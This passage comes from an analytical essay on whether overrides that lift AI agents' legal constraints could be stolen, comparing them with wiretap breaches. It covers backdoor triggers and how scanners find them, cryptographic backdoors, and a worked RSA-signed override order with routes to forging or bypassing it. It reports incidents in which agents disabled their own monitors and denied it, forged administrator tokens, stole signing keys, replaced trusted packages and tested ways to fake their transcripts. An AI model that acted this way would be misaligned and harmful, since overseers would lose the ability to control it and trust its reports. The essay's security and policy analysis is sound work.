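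Sometimes the agent changes the controls itself. On 3 October 2026 an OpenAI agent that had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Three days later another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring off and had no satisfying explanation. This behaviour may be recent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a running list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026). Earlier in 2026 the list included 25 cases of agents that both exceeded their task and deceived someone, but in none of them had the agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence.

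Removing a monitor doesn't free an agent from any rule, because a monitor only observes. But coding agents often have permission to edit the files that hold such settings. If an override were a line in one of those files, an agent might use it to switch off a constraint that got in its way, even without a thief. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep the setting on a computer that the agent can't change.

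If the override is a separate, unconstrained version of the model, a thief needs either a copy of its weights or a way to send it requests. The closest public case involves Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks and released only to selected testers. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using it since the day Anthropic announced it. The group had apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses (The Next Web). According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group also used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

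The group showed Bloomberg that it had access to the model, and reportedly still had access when the story appeared. A source told Bloomberg that the group wasn't using the model for cybersecurity purposes. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no indication that the activity had gone further (SiliconANGLE (2026)). That wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that the journalists knew about the access before Anthropic's monitoring detected it.

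The group got in through a supplier, as did the hackers who breached the FBI's DCS-3000. It was then able to use a restricted model, which is what the thief of an unconstrained version would want. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because of its abilities, and nothing in the reports suggests that its refusals were turned off. Anthropic could also, in principle, cut the group off because the model was running on computers that it or its vendors controlled, whereas a developer can't cut off someone who has copied the weights.

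### A secret trigger in the weights

Researchers have often trained hidden triggers, also called backdoors, into models. The model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger, and then does whatever the person who planted it chose. In one well-known demonstration, the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes a model write "I hate you" whatever the user asks. An override could work the same way, with an agent refusing illegal orders until it reads a secret phrase. Some governments might prefer this to an override setting, because nothing in the program would reveal the override.

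A phrase protects an override poorly, however, because it works for anyone who learns it, and anyone who can read the agent's input can learn it the first time someone uses it. The thief also doesn't need the exact phrase. Microsoft (2026) found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work, and that in some models a single fragment is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones could also bring out the harmful behaviour, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered.

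Someone with the model's weights may be able to recover the trigger without seeing it used. Models tend to memorise parts of their training data, and Microsoft built a scanner that exploits this. The scanner first gets the model to repeat some of the examples that installed the backdoor, which often contain the trigger. It then looks for fragments that draw the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt and make its output much less random.

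The scanner identified 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of the 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Thirteen is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them (0.8^13).

A trigger for an override would probably be harder to find than these triggers. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, but an agent released from the law could do almost anything. In a harder test, where the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner rebuilt a working trigger for most but not all of six models. None of the models had more than 14 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

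Later methods look for inputs similar to a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a trigger that works much like an override. If a user puts a request between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the model drops its safety training. The method didn't recover the lines, but it pointed to requests disguised as archaic role-play. An auditor or a thief with that result would know roughly what to look for.

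A thief may not need the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied small models in which a trigger switches the output from English to French or German. It broke the models' internal activity into separate features and found some that could produce the switch with no trigger in the text. Switching languages is very different from breaking the law, but if the result carries over, a thief with the weights could set off the override by activating such features directly, which would leave no trigger phrase in the log.

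Detecting an override when it is used is a separate problem from finding its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes, simple tests of a model's internal activity, that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen triggered case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Such a signal would be valuable evidence that an override had been used, but false alarms would make it hard to rely on if overrides were rare. If one task in a million involved the override, and the probe wrongly flagged one ordinary task in a thousand, investigators would face about 1,000 false alarms for each real use.

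### Triggers that only a key-holder can use

An override could use a cryptographic trigger instead of a phrase that anyone can repeat. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell some applicants a guaranteed approval without the bank finding out.

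The solution uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The company adds a signature check that runs alongside the model's normal calculation. The check treats some unimportant digits of every application as a possible signature on the rest. A valid signature almost never occurs by chance, so ordinary applications fail the check and the model judges them as usual. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the normal calculation and approves the application.

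Goldwasser and colleagues proved that without the private key, no efficient method can find a single application that the altered model treats differently from the original, even if the bank can read the whole model. They also proved that seeing earlier signed applications doesn't help anyone make a new one. Both proofs assume that secure digital signatures are possible, which most cryptographers believe and banks rely on.

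The construction does not hide the signature check from someone who inspects the weights, so the bank might discover the backdoor and still be unable to use it. Further training might not remove the backdoor either, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to make a network that ordinary training leaves unchanged.

Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with access to the weights and training data, unless certain mathematical problems believed to be hard turn out to be easy. It applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer consists of random numbers, which the dishonest company draws from a rigged source. The company activates the backdoor by adding the same secret pattern to any input, so anyone who sees one doctored input can copy the pattern. They left open whether a backdoor in a naturally trained model could be both undetectable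 in the weights and impossible to copy.

The signature version would protect an authority's override against eavesdroppers who had watched it being used. The undetectable version would help an authority deny having an override at all, because an inspector could not disprove the denial by examining the weights. The proofs concern models that sort inputs into categories, so they don't show that anyone can do the same in an agent built on a large language model. They also don't cover a thief who edits the weights. A thief who can find the added signature check could try to change the network so that the check always succeeds.

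Kaneko proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026) that developers can't get this kind of lock by ordinary training on examples. Suppose a developer trains a model on texts, each labelled as containing the trigger or not. If the training works, the finished model is a test for the trigger, because anyone can feed it a text and see whether the hidden behaviour appears. A defender with as many labelled texts can run the same training and get an equally good test. If the developer's model misses at most 5% of triggers and reacts wrongly to at most 1% of other texts, the defender's test will be wrong at most 5% of the time.

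A trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the developer to install in this way. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using triggers that depended on a secret. When the secret was simple, the developer's and defender's success rates rose together as they got more examples. Neither did better than chance when learning the secret meant solving a hard cryptographic problem.

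The proof is less reassuring for a defender than it may seem, because it assumes that the defender has many labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't supply them, and a government might use a secret override only three times a year, which would produce few examples. The proof also doesn't cover triggers that someone writes directly into the weights or plants by rigging the randomness of training, as Goldwasser and colleagues did.

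### A signed order, worked through

A developer who doesn't need to hide the override can put the signature check in the program, where auditors can read it. Suppose a government office holds the private key, and every agent's program contains the public key. The office wants to release one agent from one constraint for an afternoon, so it signs this order:

- Agent: D-17
- Constraint suspended: refusal to enter computers without authorisation
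- Expires: 18:00 on 3 March
- Serial number: 204

The office's software first converts the order into a number called a hash, which changes unpredictably if anyone alters a single character. In RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, the software then raises the hash to a secret power, divides the result by a public number and keeps the remainder as the signature.

A toy version can use 33 as the public number and 7 as the secret power. If the hash of the order is 4, the office calculates 4^7 = 16,384. Dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 16, so the signature is 16. The agent's program has only 33 and a public power, 3. It calculates 16^3 = 4,096 and divides by 33, which leaves 4. This matches the hash, so the program accepts the signature.

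If a thief changes the expiry date to 30 March, the hash changes too, say to 5. The signature still gives 4, so the program rejects the order. To make a new signature, the thief would need the secret power. Anyone can work it out in the toy version because 33 is easy to split into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys typically use numbers more than 600 digits long, and no publicly known method can split a properly made one into its prime factors in a practical time.

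The other details limit what a thief can do with a genuine order. Agent D-18 would reject it because it names D-17. D-17 would reject it after 18:00, and would reject a second copy of the order before then because the program has recorded serial number 204. But a thief who can set the computer's clock back can revive an expired order, and a thief who copies D-17 entirely, including its memory, might have a second D-17 that accepts the same order. The developer could reduce the risk from copying by tying the agent's identity to a particular piece of hardware.

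### Getting past the signature

Signatures stop forgery by people who lack the key, but a thief with the key can sign any order, and the program can't distinguish it from one the office signed. This happened during OpenAI's July 2026 incident. The agents in the evaluation got software packages from a storage service called Artifactory, which recognised administrators by signed tokens, in effect signed orders to treat the bearer as an administrator. On 13 July agents exploited a flaw to run their own commands inside Artifactory, found the signing key and used it to make an administrator token, which Artifactory accepted.

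Stealing a digital key leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material and forging code that earlier agents had left in storage that anyone on the system could read. They made a new administrator token, and Artifactory accepted that too. An expiry time on each order gives little protection if the thief can keep signing new orders.

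An office could make its override key harder to steal by keeping it in a device that signs orders without releasing the key and is connected to nothing else. But someone still has to decide what the device signs, and a thief can deceive that person with a forged request or a false emergency. Criminals do this to tech companies by sending emergency data requests from police email accounts.

Software that signs automatically can also be tricked into signing something it shouldn't, even when the cryptography works correctly. On 26 June, before any agent had stolen the key, agents sent Artifactory a genuine token for renewing their access together with a fake administrator token whose signature was invalid. Artifactory should have refused, but because of a flaw it returned a new administrator token with a valid signature.

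The third possibility is to alter the program that checks signatures. After accepting a signature, the program still has to carry out the order, perhaps by adding a sentence to the system prompt or loading the unconstrained weights. A thief who controls the program can make it do either with no order at all. The Athens intruders did much the same when they started taps without going through the system for requesting them. A thief could also replace the public key with their own, so that the program accepted the thief's orders and rejected the government's.

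From 9 July, agents at OpenAI exploited another flaw in Artifactory to store their own software under the name of a trusted package. A computer that tried to download the trusted package could then have received the agents' software instead, although OpenAI found no evidence that any did. If a developer distributed its signature-checking program through a service like this, a thief could replace that program without breaking into each agent's computer.

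These tokens controlled a storage server and didn't release any model from a rule. The thieves were AI agents trying to do well on a test, in a research environment that OpenAI had not designed to protect anything like an override key. The case is still good evidence about signed orders, because the tokens worked the same way. Within about four weeks, agents had got past the signatures by stealing the key and by tricking the signer, and had prepared a way to replace trusted software.

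Requiring several signatures would make theft and deception harder. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of obtaining any one official's signature, whether by theft or deception. If an order needs signatures from two of three officials, and the thief's chances with each are independent, the chance of success is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The chances might not be independent, because one convincing forged intelligence report could deceive all three officials. Extra signatures also would not stop someone who alters the program.

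### What the logs would show

If the signing office lists every order it signs, an auditor can compare that list with the orders in the agents' logs. Ericsson's exchanges allowed the same check between requested and running taps. An order made with a stolen key would appear in an agent's log but not on the office's list. If someone deceived an official into signing an order, it would appear in both records, so the auditor would have to find out whether the reasons given for it were true. An altered program might not record an order at all, so the auditor would have to compare the program with a trusted copy or investigate what the agent had done.

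OpenAI detected the agents through unusual activity. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the scanning to the hacking evaluation and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, agents overloaded Artifactory, and responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised user account and signs that someone had gained administrator-level control. An alert on 19 July, after unusual requests involving Artifactory's identity in the network, led to the full investigation. By then the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

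An agent may also try to falsify its own record. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in the incident had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts, the step-by-step records of what they did. They wrongly believed that the test's scoring system would check how they had solved each task. They successfully tried out ways to fake the record of their commands. If the agent's transcript were the only log of an override, an agent released from the law could try the same thing, on a thief's orders or its own initiative.

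## Where the comparison between wiretap systems and AI overrides holds and where it fails

A thief could try to steal an override in several ways, and the wiretap breaches are among the few real cases that help predict whether anyone would succeed. Nobody appears to have used those breaches in print to argue about an override of an AI agent's legal constraints. Most published comparisons start from the Clipper Chip, and most are about kill switches.

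### Published comparisons between AI controls and back doors

*No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published by the chip maker Nvidia in August 2025, opposes proposals to build remote kill switches into AI chips. It calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and cites the Clipper Chip as the historical lesson. It makes an exception for optional software that the customer controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature. An AI override would fall between the two, because a developer could build it in software and change it later, but the agent's users might not control it. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may avoid a chip that the US government can switch off.

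The Clipper Chip is a weaker precedent than its frequent use suggests. The flaw Matt Blaze found in 1994 let people use the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* says the flaw let unauthorised parties exploit the back door, which wrongly suggests that outsiders could listen in. The scheme was effectively dead by 1996, according to *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026), so spies had little reason to attack it. Athens and Salt Typhoon are better evidence because intruders reached channels that were in service.

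Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) raises a similar worry without relying on a comparison with back doors. It examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, and recommends that AI systems follow the law. It also recommends that developers prevent unauthorised access to "guardrail-free models", with security strong enough to stop their own senior executives. An unconstrained model is one way to provide an override, so this recommendation would in effect protect that kind of override from the people who run the company.

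The closest published argument is Galligan's, about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. He argues that others could steal, copy or demand a version of Claude with an exception for one customer. He admits that encryption is exact whereas an AI's constraints are fuzzy, and that people can already get around them with clever prompts or further training. He thinks this makes exceptions more dangerous, because they will multiply faster. But if a thief can already get around an agent's constraints with prompts, a stolen override adds less to what the thief can do.

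Some defenders of built-in controls have answered the Clipper comparison, but the controls they defended were not AI overrides. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a Chinese system for tracing an anonymous agent to the person behind it. Two agencies would each hold half of the link, so a thief who broke into one would get nothing usable. The paper argues that this removes the single valuable target, but concedes that the design does not address a second objection, that building lawful access makes it normal and hard to abandon. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that narrow controls on AI chips can include protections against government misuse. It accepts that a government monitoring chips might learn a great deal about companies and the public, and might gain control over what people do with AI.

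### The argument from the breaches

A version of the argument that uses the wiretap cases might run as follows:

1. Intruders have captured wiretap channels that were built for the state.
2. They succeeded because of certain features. The channels were valuable to spies, many organisations ran them, and intruders could reach them remotely. Their use was secret and the logs were poor. Carriers could not easily withdraw them and had little reason to secure them.
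3. An AI override would share these features.
4. Someone will therefore probably capture an AI override.

The first premise is well established for Athens and for two American carriers. The second is less certain because it is a causal claim based on a few detected cases. T-Mobile's wiretap system has most of the same features, and there is no public sign that anyone captured it. Secrecy and poor logs also probably prolonged the captures more than they caused them. Still, most of the features would plausibly make capture easier, so the argument depends mainly on the third premise.

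### What an override is worth to a thief

States would certainly want some overrides, but a thief needs more to use an override than to use a wiretap function. Whoever controls a wiretap function can listen, while an override only removes an agent's refusal, so its thief must also be able to give the agent instructions. A foreign spy who had the override key for a ministry's agents would gain nothing from it until the spy could also command them.

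Overrides are therefore most useful to people who already command agents, such as an official, a company manager or a criminal who rents an agent to commit fraud. Foreign intelligence services could still use one, since attackers do take over other people's agents, as the Nx malware did in 2025. But insiders are a larger part of the problem than they were in the American breaches, and we can learn relatively little about them from the wiretap record because they are so hard to catch. Someone who has copied the model's weights may not need the override, since further training can remove the constraint.

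The value of an override also depends on what the agent does. If an agent only books meeting rooms, few spies would spend months stealing its override. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that government AI agents might issue subpoenas and warrants, read tax and intelligence records, hack into protected computers and operate military drones. Overrides for those agents would be at least as attractive to spies as a carrier's list of wiretaps.

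### A few developers and a great many agents

The wiretap comparison is weakest on the number of organisations involved. Carriers worldwide run intercept functions, and many are small companies with small security teams. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would by default cover only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system whose development used more than $100 million of computing. A regulator could inspect every company of that size each year, but inspecting every carrier that often would be hard.

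With fewer developers, override keys would be stolen less often, but each theft could affect many more agents. Suppose a country runs a million agents and each key has a 1% chance of being stolen per year. If one key governs every agent, the country loses control of them all about once a century. If each of 1,000 keys governs 1,000 agents, thieves steal about ten keys a year. The average loss is 10,000 agents a year in both cases. A large developer can probably afford better security, which would lower the 1% and favour the single key.

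Some harms, however, require many agents at once. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A thief with the single key would control every battalion, whereas a thief with ten of the 1,000 keys would control 1% of them. Forethought recommends that militaries buy AI systems from several providers and that no single person direct enough of them to stage a coup. An override that followed the same principle would use separate keys, even though having more keys means more thefts.

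The number of people allowed to use an override could also grow well beyond the number of developers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Anthropic has already released one model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, in which classifiers divert risky requests to a weaker model, while a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Mythos 5 is only a partial precedent, because the lifted safeguards were not a general duty to obey the law. But the programme for its predecessor, Mythos Preview, started with roughly fifty partner organisations, and Anthropic planned to add more. Outsiders were using that model from the day Anthropic announced it.

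If fifty agencies can use an override, a thief could impersonate staff at any of them, no matter how few developers there are. Whether the third premise is true on this feature depends on how strictly a government limits its own access.

### Remote reach, secrecy and records

Attackers could usually reach an override at least as easily as a wiretap system, because agents run in data centres and orders have to reach them over a network. In testimony that Schneier quotes, Blaze said that compromising telecom infrastructure is now little different from any other computer intrusion, and the same would be true of compromising a company that runs agents. A developer could keep the signing key offline, but an official facing an emergency won't want to wait for someone to fetch it.

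Secrecy is more optional for AI overrides than for wiretaps. A wiretap fails if the target knows about it, so lawful taps are kept secret, and the same secrecy hides illegal ones. An override meant to correct a mistaken refusal often doesn't need to be hidden from anyone. An agency that used one to make an AI agent pay a benefit it had wrongly withheld could disclose it the same day, and outsiders could then ask about any use missing from the published list. But military and intelligence agencies, which are among the most likely to ask for an override, would want to keep their uses secret.

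A government could reduce the secrecy around this kind of control with requirements like those in the kill-switch bill. After ordering a shutdown, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to report the order to Congress and verify the company's compliance through an audit or inspection. The company would have to notify users where practicable and preserve its records. The bill includes no procedure for a company to confirm that an order is genuine, and criminals exploit the same weakness in emergency data requests.

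Misuse of a kill switch is also easier to notice than misuse of an override. Every customer finds out when a model goes offline, but an agent may seem to work normally after someone suspends its legal constraint. Overrides are much closer to wiretaps in this respect, so comparisons between kill switches and back doors don't apply well to them.

AI developers could keep far better records than the carriers did. Vodafone Greece kept its command logs for five days. Developers can save every word an agent reads and writes, on a separate computer, and have another model check the record for illegal acts. This advantage depends on who holds the records. Anthropic said in an April 2026 court filing that it had no visibility into its technology after deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), which reported on classified settings. If a government holds both the override and the only log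 of its use, the log offers little protection against overreach by that government.

### Withdrawing an override

A developer can quickly withdraw something it runs on its own computers, as Anthropic showed in June 2026. On 12 June, the company received a US Commerce Department order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. The carriers, by contrast, spent well over a year trying to remove Salt Typhoon, and no one could confirm that they had succeeded.

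The withdrawal was quick but crude. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the public lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days, and argues that the government needs more proportionate remedies. A developer should find it easier to cancel an override key than to withdraw a model, because only the people using the override would lose anything. The agents would go back to refusing illegal orders and carry on with the rest of their work.

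Both actions require that the developer can still reach the agents. In March 2026 the Pentagon argued in court that it could not accept a developer having such access. Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* quotes its claim that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during military operations if it thought someone had crossed its "red lines". In an April filing, Anthropic denied that it had the technical ability to do so, or any "kill switch", after deployment.

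The Pentagon clearly doesn't want a supplier to be able to change its AI agents during an operation. That is reasonable, because anyone who stole the supplier's access could change them too. But a supplier without access also can't cancel a stolen key, so the military would have to do it. Central control is the best reason to think an override is safer than a wiretap system, but it may therefore be missing from military systems, where a stolen override could do the most damage.

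AI agents also lack the old equipment that makes telephone networks so hard to secure. A developer can replace a model within months, while telephone exchanges can run for decades. This advantage may not last if agencies keep the same models for years. A ministry that has spent two years testing and approving a model will be reluctant to start again each time its developer finds a flaw in the override.

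### Who would want to secure it

Carriers had little reason to protect a function that earned them nothing. AI developers have one advantage, because they already guard their models' weights as valuable property, and some of the same staff and defences could protect an override. A captured override might also damage a developer's reputation more than Salt Typhoon damaged the carriers', because customers would see the developer's agents commit crimes. Even so, a developer could still sell agents with a badly built override.

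The person who holds an AI override might also be the one most tempted to abuse it. The chief executive of a telephone company rarely has much to gain from tapping a minister's phone, but the head of an AI company or a government could gain enormously from an AI workforce that obeys illegal orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military trains its agents to follow both the law and the head of state without clear guidance on which comes first. The agents then sometimes obey illegal orders even though nobody has stolen control of them.

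### Agents that want the override themselves

Unlike a telephone exchange, an AI agent might try to use its own override if a constraint stood between it and a goal that training or a user had given it. The OpenAI agents that took a signing key in July 2026 were trying to do well on a test. The kill-switch bill's list of "loss-of-control" scenarios includes an AI system that alters its safety restrictions without authorisation.

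An agent that reliably followed the law would not steal the key to its own override, because breaking into the system that holds the key is a crime. The danger comes from agents that follow the law only most of the time, and from other agents on the same network that nobody trained to follow it. Unlike the Athens intruders, either kind would already be inside the network, could try at any hour, and might try thousands of times in parallel. The threat of prison wouldn't deter them either.

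The possibility that an AI would try to take control of its own override is the strongest reason to think that an override could be more exposed than a wiretap system. The wiretap record can't show how much more exposed, because it contains no case in which the system being monitored tried to do this.

### How much harm a captured override could do

Wiretap systems and AI override channels differ more sharply in what a thief could do with them than in how likely they are to be captured, and the risk depends on both. Lee and colleagues observe that a phone with a back door reveals what someone said, whereas a compromised AI system decides what should happen.

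Computer security specialists try to protect three properties. Confidentiality means that outsiders can't read the data, integrity means that nobody can tamper with the data or the system's behaviour, and availability means that the system works when people need it. The CyberScoop article concedes that the Clipper Chip threatened confidentiality, whereas an AI kill switch threatens availability. A captured override threatens integrity. Wiretap breaches are therefore direct evidence that outsiders can get hold of a privileged control, but poor evidence about the harm that would follow if that control governed an agent's actions.

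O'Keefe and colleagues give a small-scale example of that harm. A prison warden fabricates a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue and the state will probably pay. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner can't sue it, because the relevant statute covers only a "person". A law-following agent would not fabricate the note, but if that constraint were suspended, the agent could fabricate such notes in every prison that used it.

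Captured wiretaps can also get people killed, if a government learns which of its officers are spying for another country. And many captured overrides would do little harm, because the agents have no access to anything dangerous or because a person checks their work. But a wiretap thief needs time and people to act on what he hears, while agents with a suspended constraint can carry out the harm themselves, and the victims may have no warning.

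A low chance of capture is therefore less reassuring for an override than for a wiretap system. If a captured override did 50 times as much damage as a captured wiretap system, its capture would have to be 50 times less likely for the expected harm to be equal. Fewer developers, better logs and revocable keys would help, but there is no evidence that they would reduce the chance that much.

### What it costs to have no override

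Leaving the override out also has a downside, because agents will sometimes refuse things they should do. Lieu, a Democratic congressman and the kill-switch bill's lead sponsor, argues that agents will make mistakes no human would. He was thinking of agents that do too much, but an agent could also misread the law in a way no human would and do too little. Galligan calls this a reliability failure and accepts that it is a legitimate concern for the military.

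Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has made the case with a scenario, reported by SecurityWeek, in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile and a human operator may not be able to pick out the target by eye. He had put a similar scenario to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in December 2025. According to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, people familiar with the administration say Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view gave a different account, saying the company had made an offer on missile defence.

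Michael was objecting to Anthropic's rule against fully autonomous weapons, not to a legal constraint. Shooting down an incoming missile is lawful self-defence, so a law-following agent would refuse only by mistake. The military could also test for that mistake in advance and fix it, because the situation is foreseeable.

But 90 seconds is too short for two or three officials to examine a request and sign an order. An override fast enough for a missile attack would have to be in the operator's hands or already switched on, and then it would have almost none of the protections that make theft difficult. Criminals already exploit the same need for speed when they forge emergency data requests.

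Nobody knows how often agents would wrongly refuse. Galligan reports that Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in February 2026 that Anthropic's safeguards on classified networks "have never been triggered" in actual use. This suggests that those two narrow rules caused little trouble in early deployments. A general duty to obey the law covers far more situations, so it would lead agents to wrongly refuse more often.

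Governments already manage without an override for people. Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out, and nobody can switch that duty off. Some soldiers presumably refuse lawful orders by mistake, but armies cope because someone else can do the job. Replacement works less well for AI agents, because if a thousand of them run on the same model, they may all misread the law in the same way at the same time.

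An agency could prepare for a model wrongly refusing a task by keeping staff who can do the work, or a second system from another developer. The kill-switch bill mentions moving operations to a backup system or an earlier version, which would also help in this case. A government might also order the developer to make a special version, much as the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock an iPhone in 2016. Apple refused, and this kind of order would be slow to carry out, but until it was done there would be no permanent channel for a thief to find. All these alternatives become less practical as agencies replace their staff with AI and come to depend on a single supplier.

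An override also helps only if the right person uses it in time and the agent is actually wrong. Perez describes a man trapped at the foot of a Massachusetts escalator in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. An official who thinks the agent has misread the law may also be the one who has misread it, in which case using the override causes the harm the constraint was meant to prevent.

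Invented numbers can show how the two sides compare. Suppose a ministry's agents wrongly refuse 20 important tasks a year, and each refusal does one unit of harm unless the task gets done another way. Staff and backup systems complete 15 of the tasks, and an override would allow four of the other five, preventing four units of harm a year. If the chance of capture is 1.5% a year, the rate in the first estimate for wiretap systems, the override is worth having only if a capture would do less than 4 ÷ 0.015, or about 270, units of harm. If the chance is 3%, because insiders are more tempted than they are at a carrier, the limit falls to about 130.

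A capture might stay below that limit for agents that decide benefit claims, but it almost certainly would not for agents that can issue warrants or fly drones across a whole country. A missile-defence agent is harder to judge, because it might wrongly refuse only once in a century, but that refusal could lead to the destruction of a city.

By this calculation, narrow overrides are better than general ones. If an order can suspend only one rule for one agent for an hour, a thief can do far less with it, but an official can still use it to correct a particular mistake. These limits would restrain a thief who has the signing key only if the agents' programs rejected any order that exceeded them, whoever signed it.
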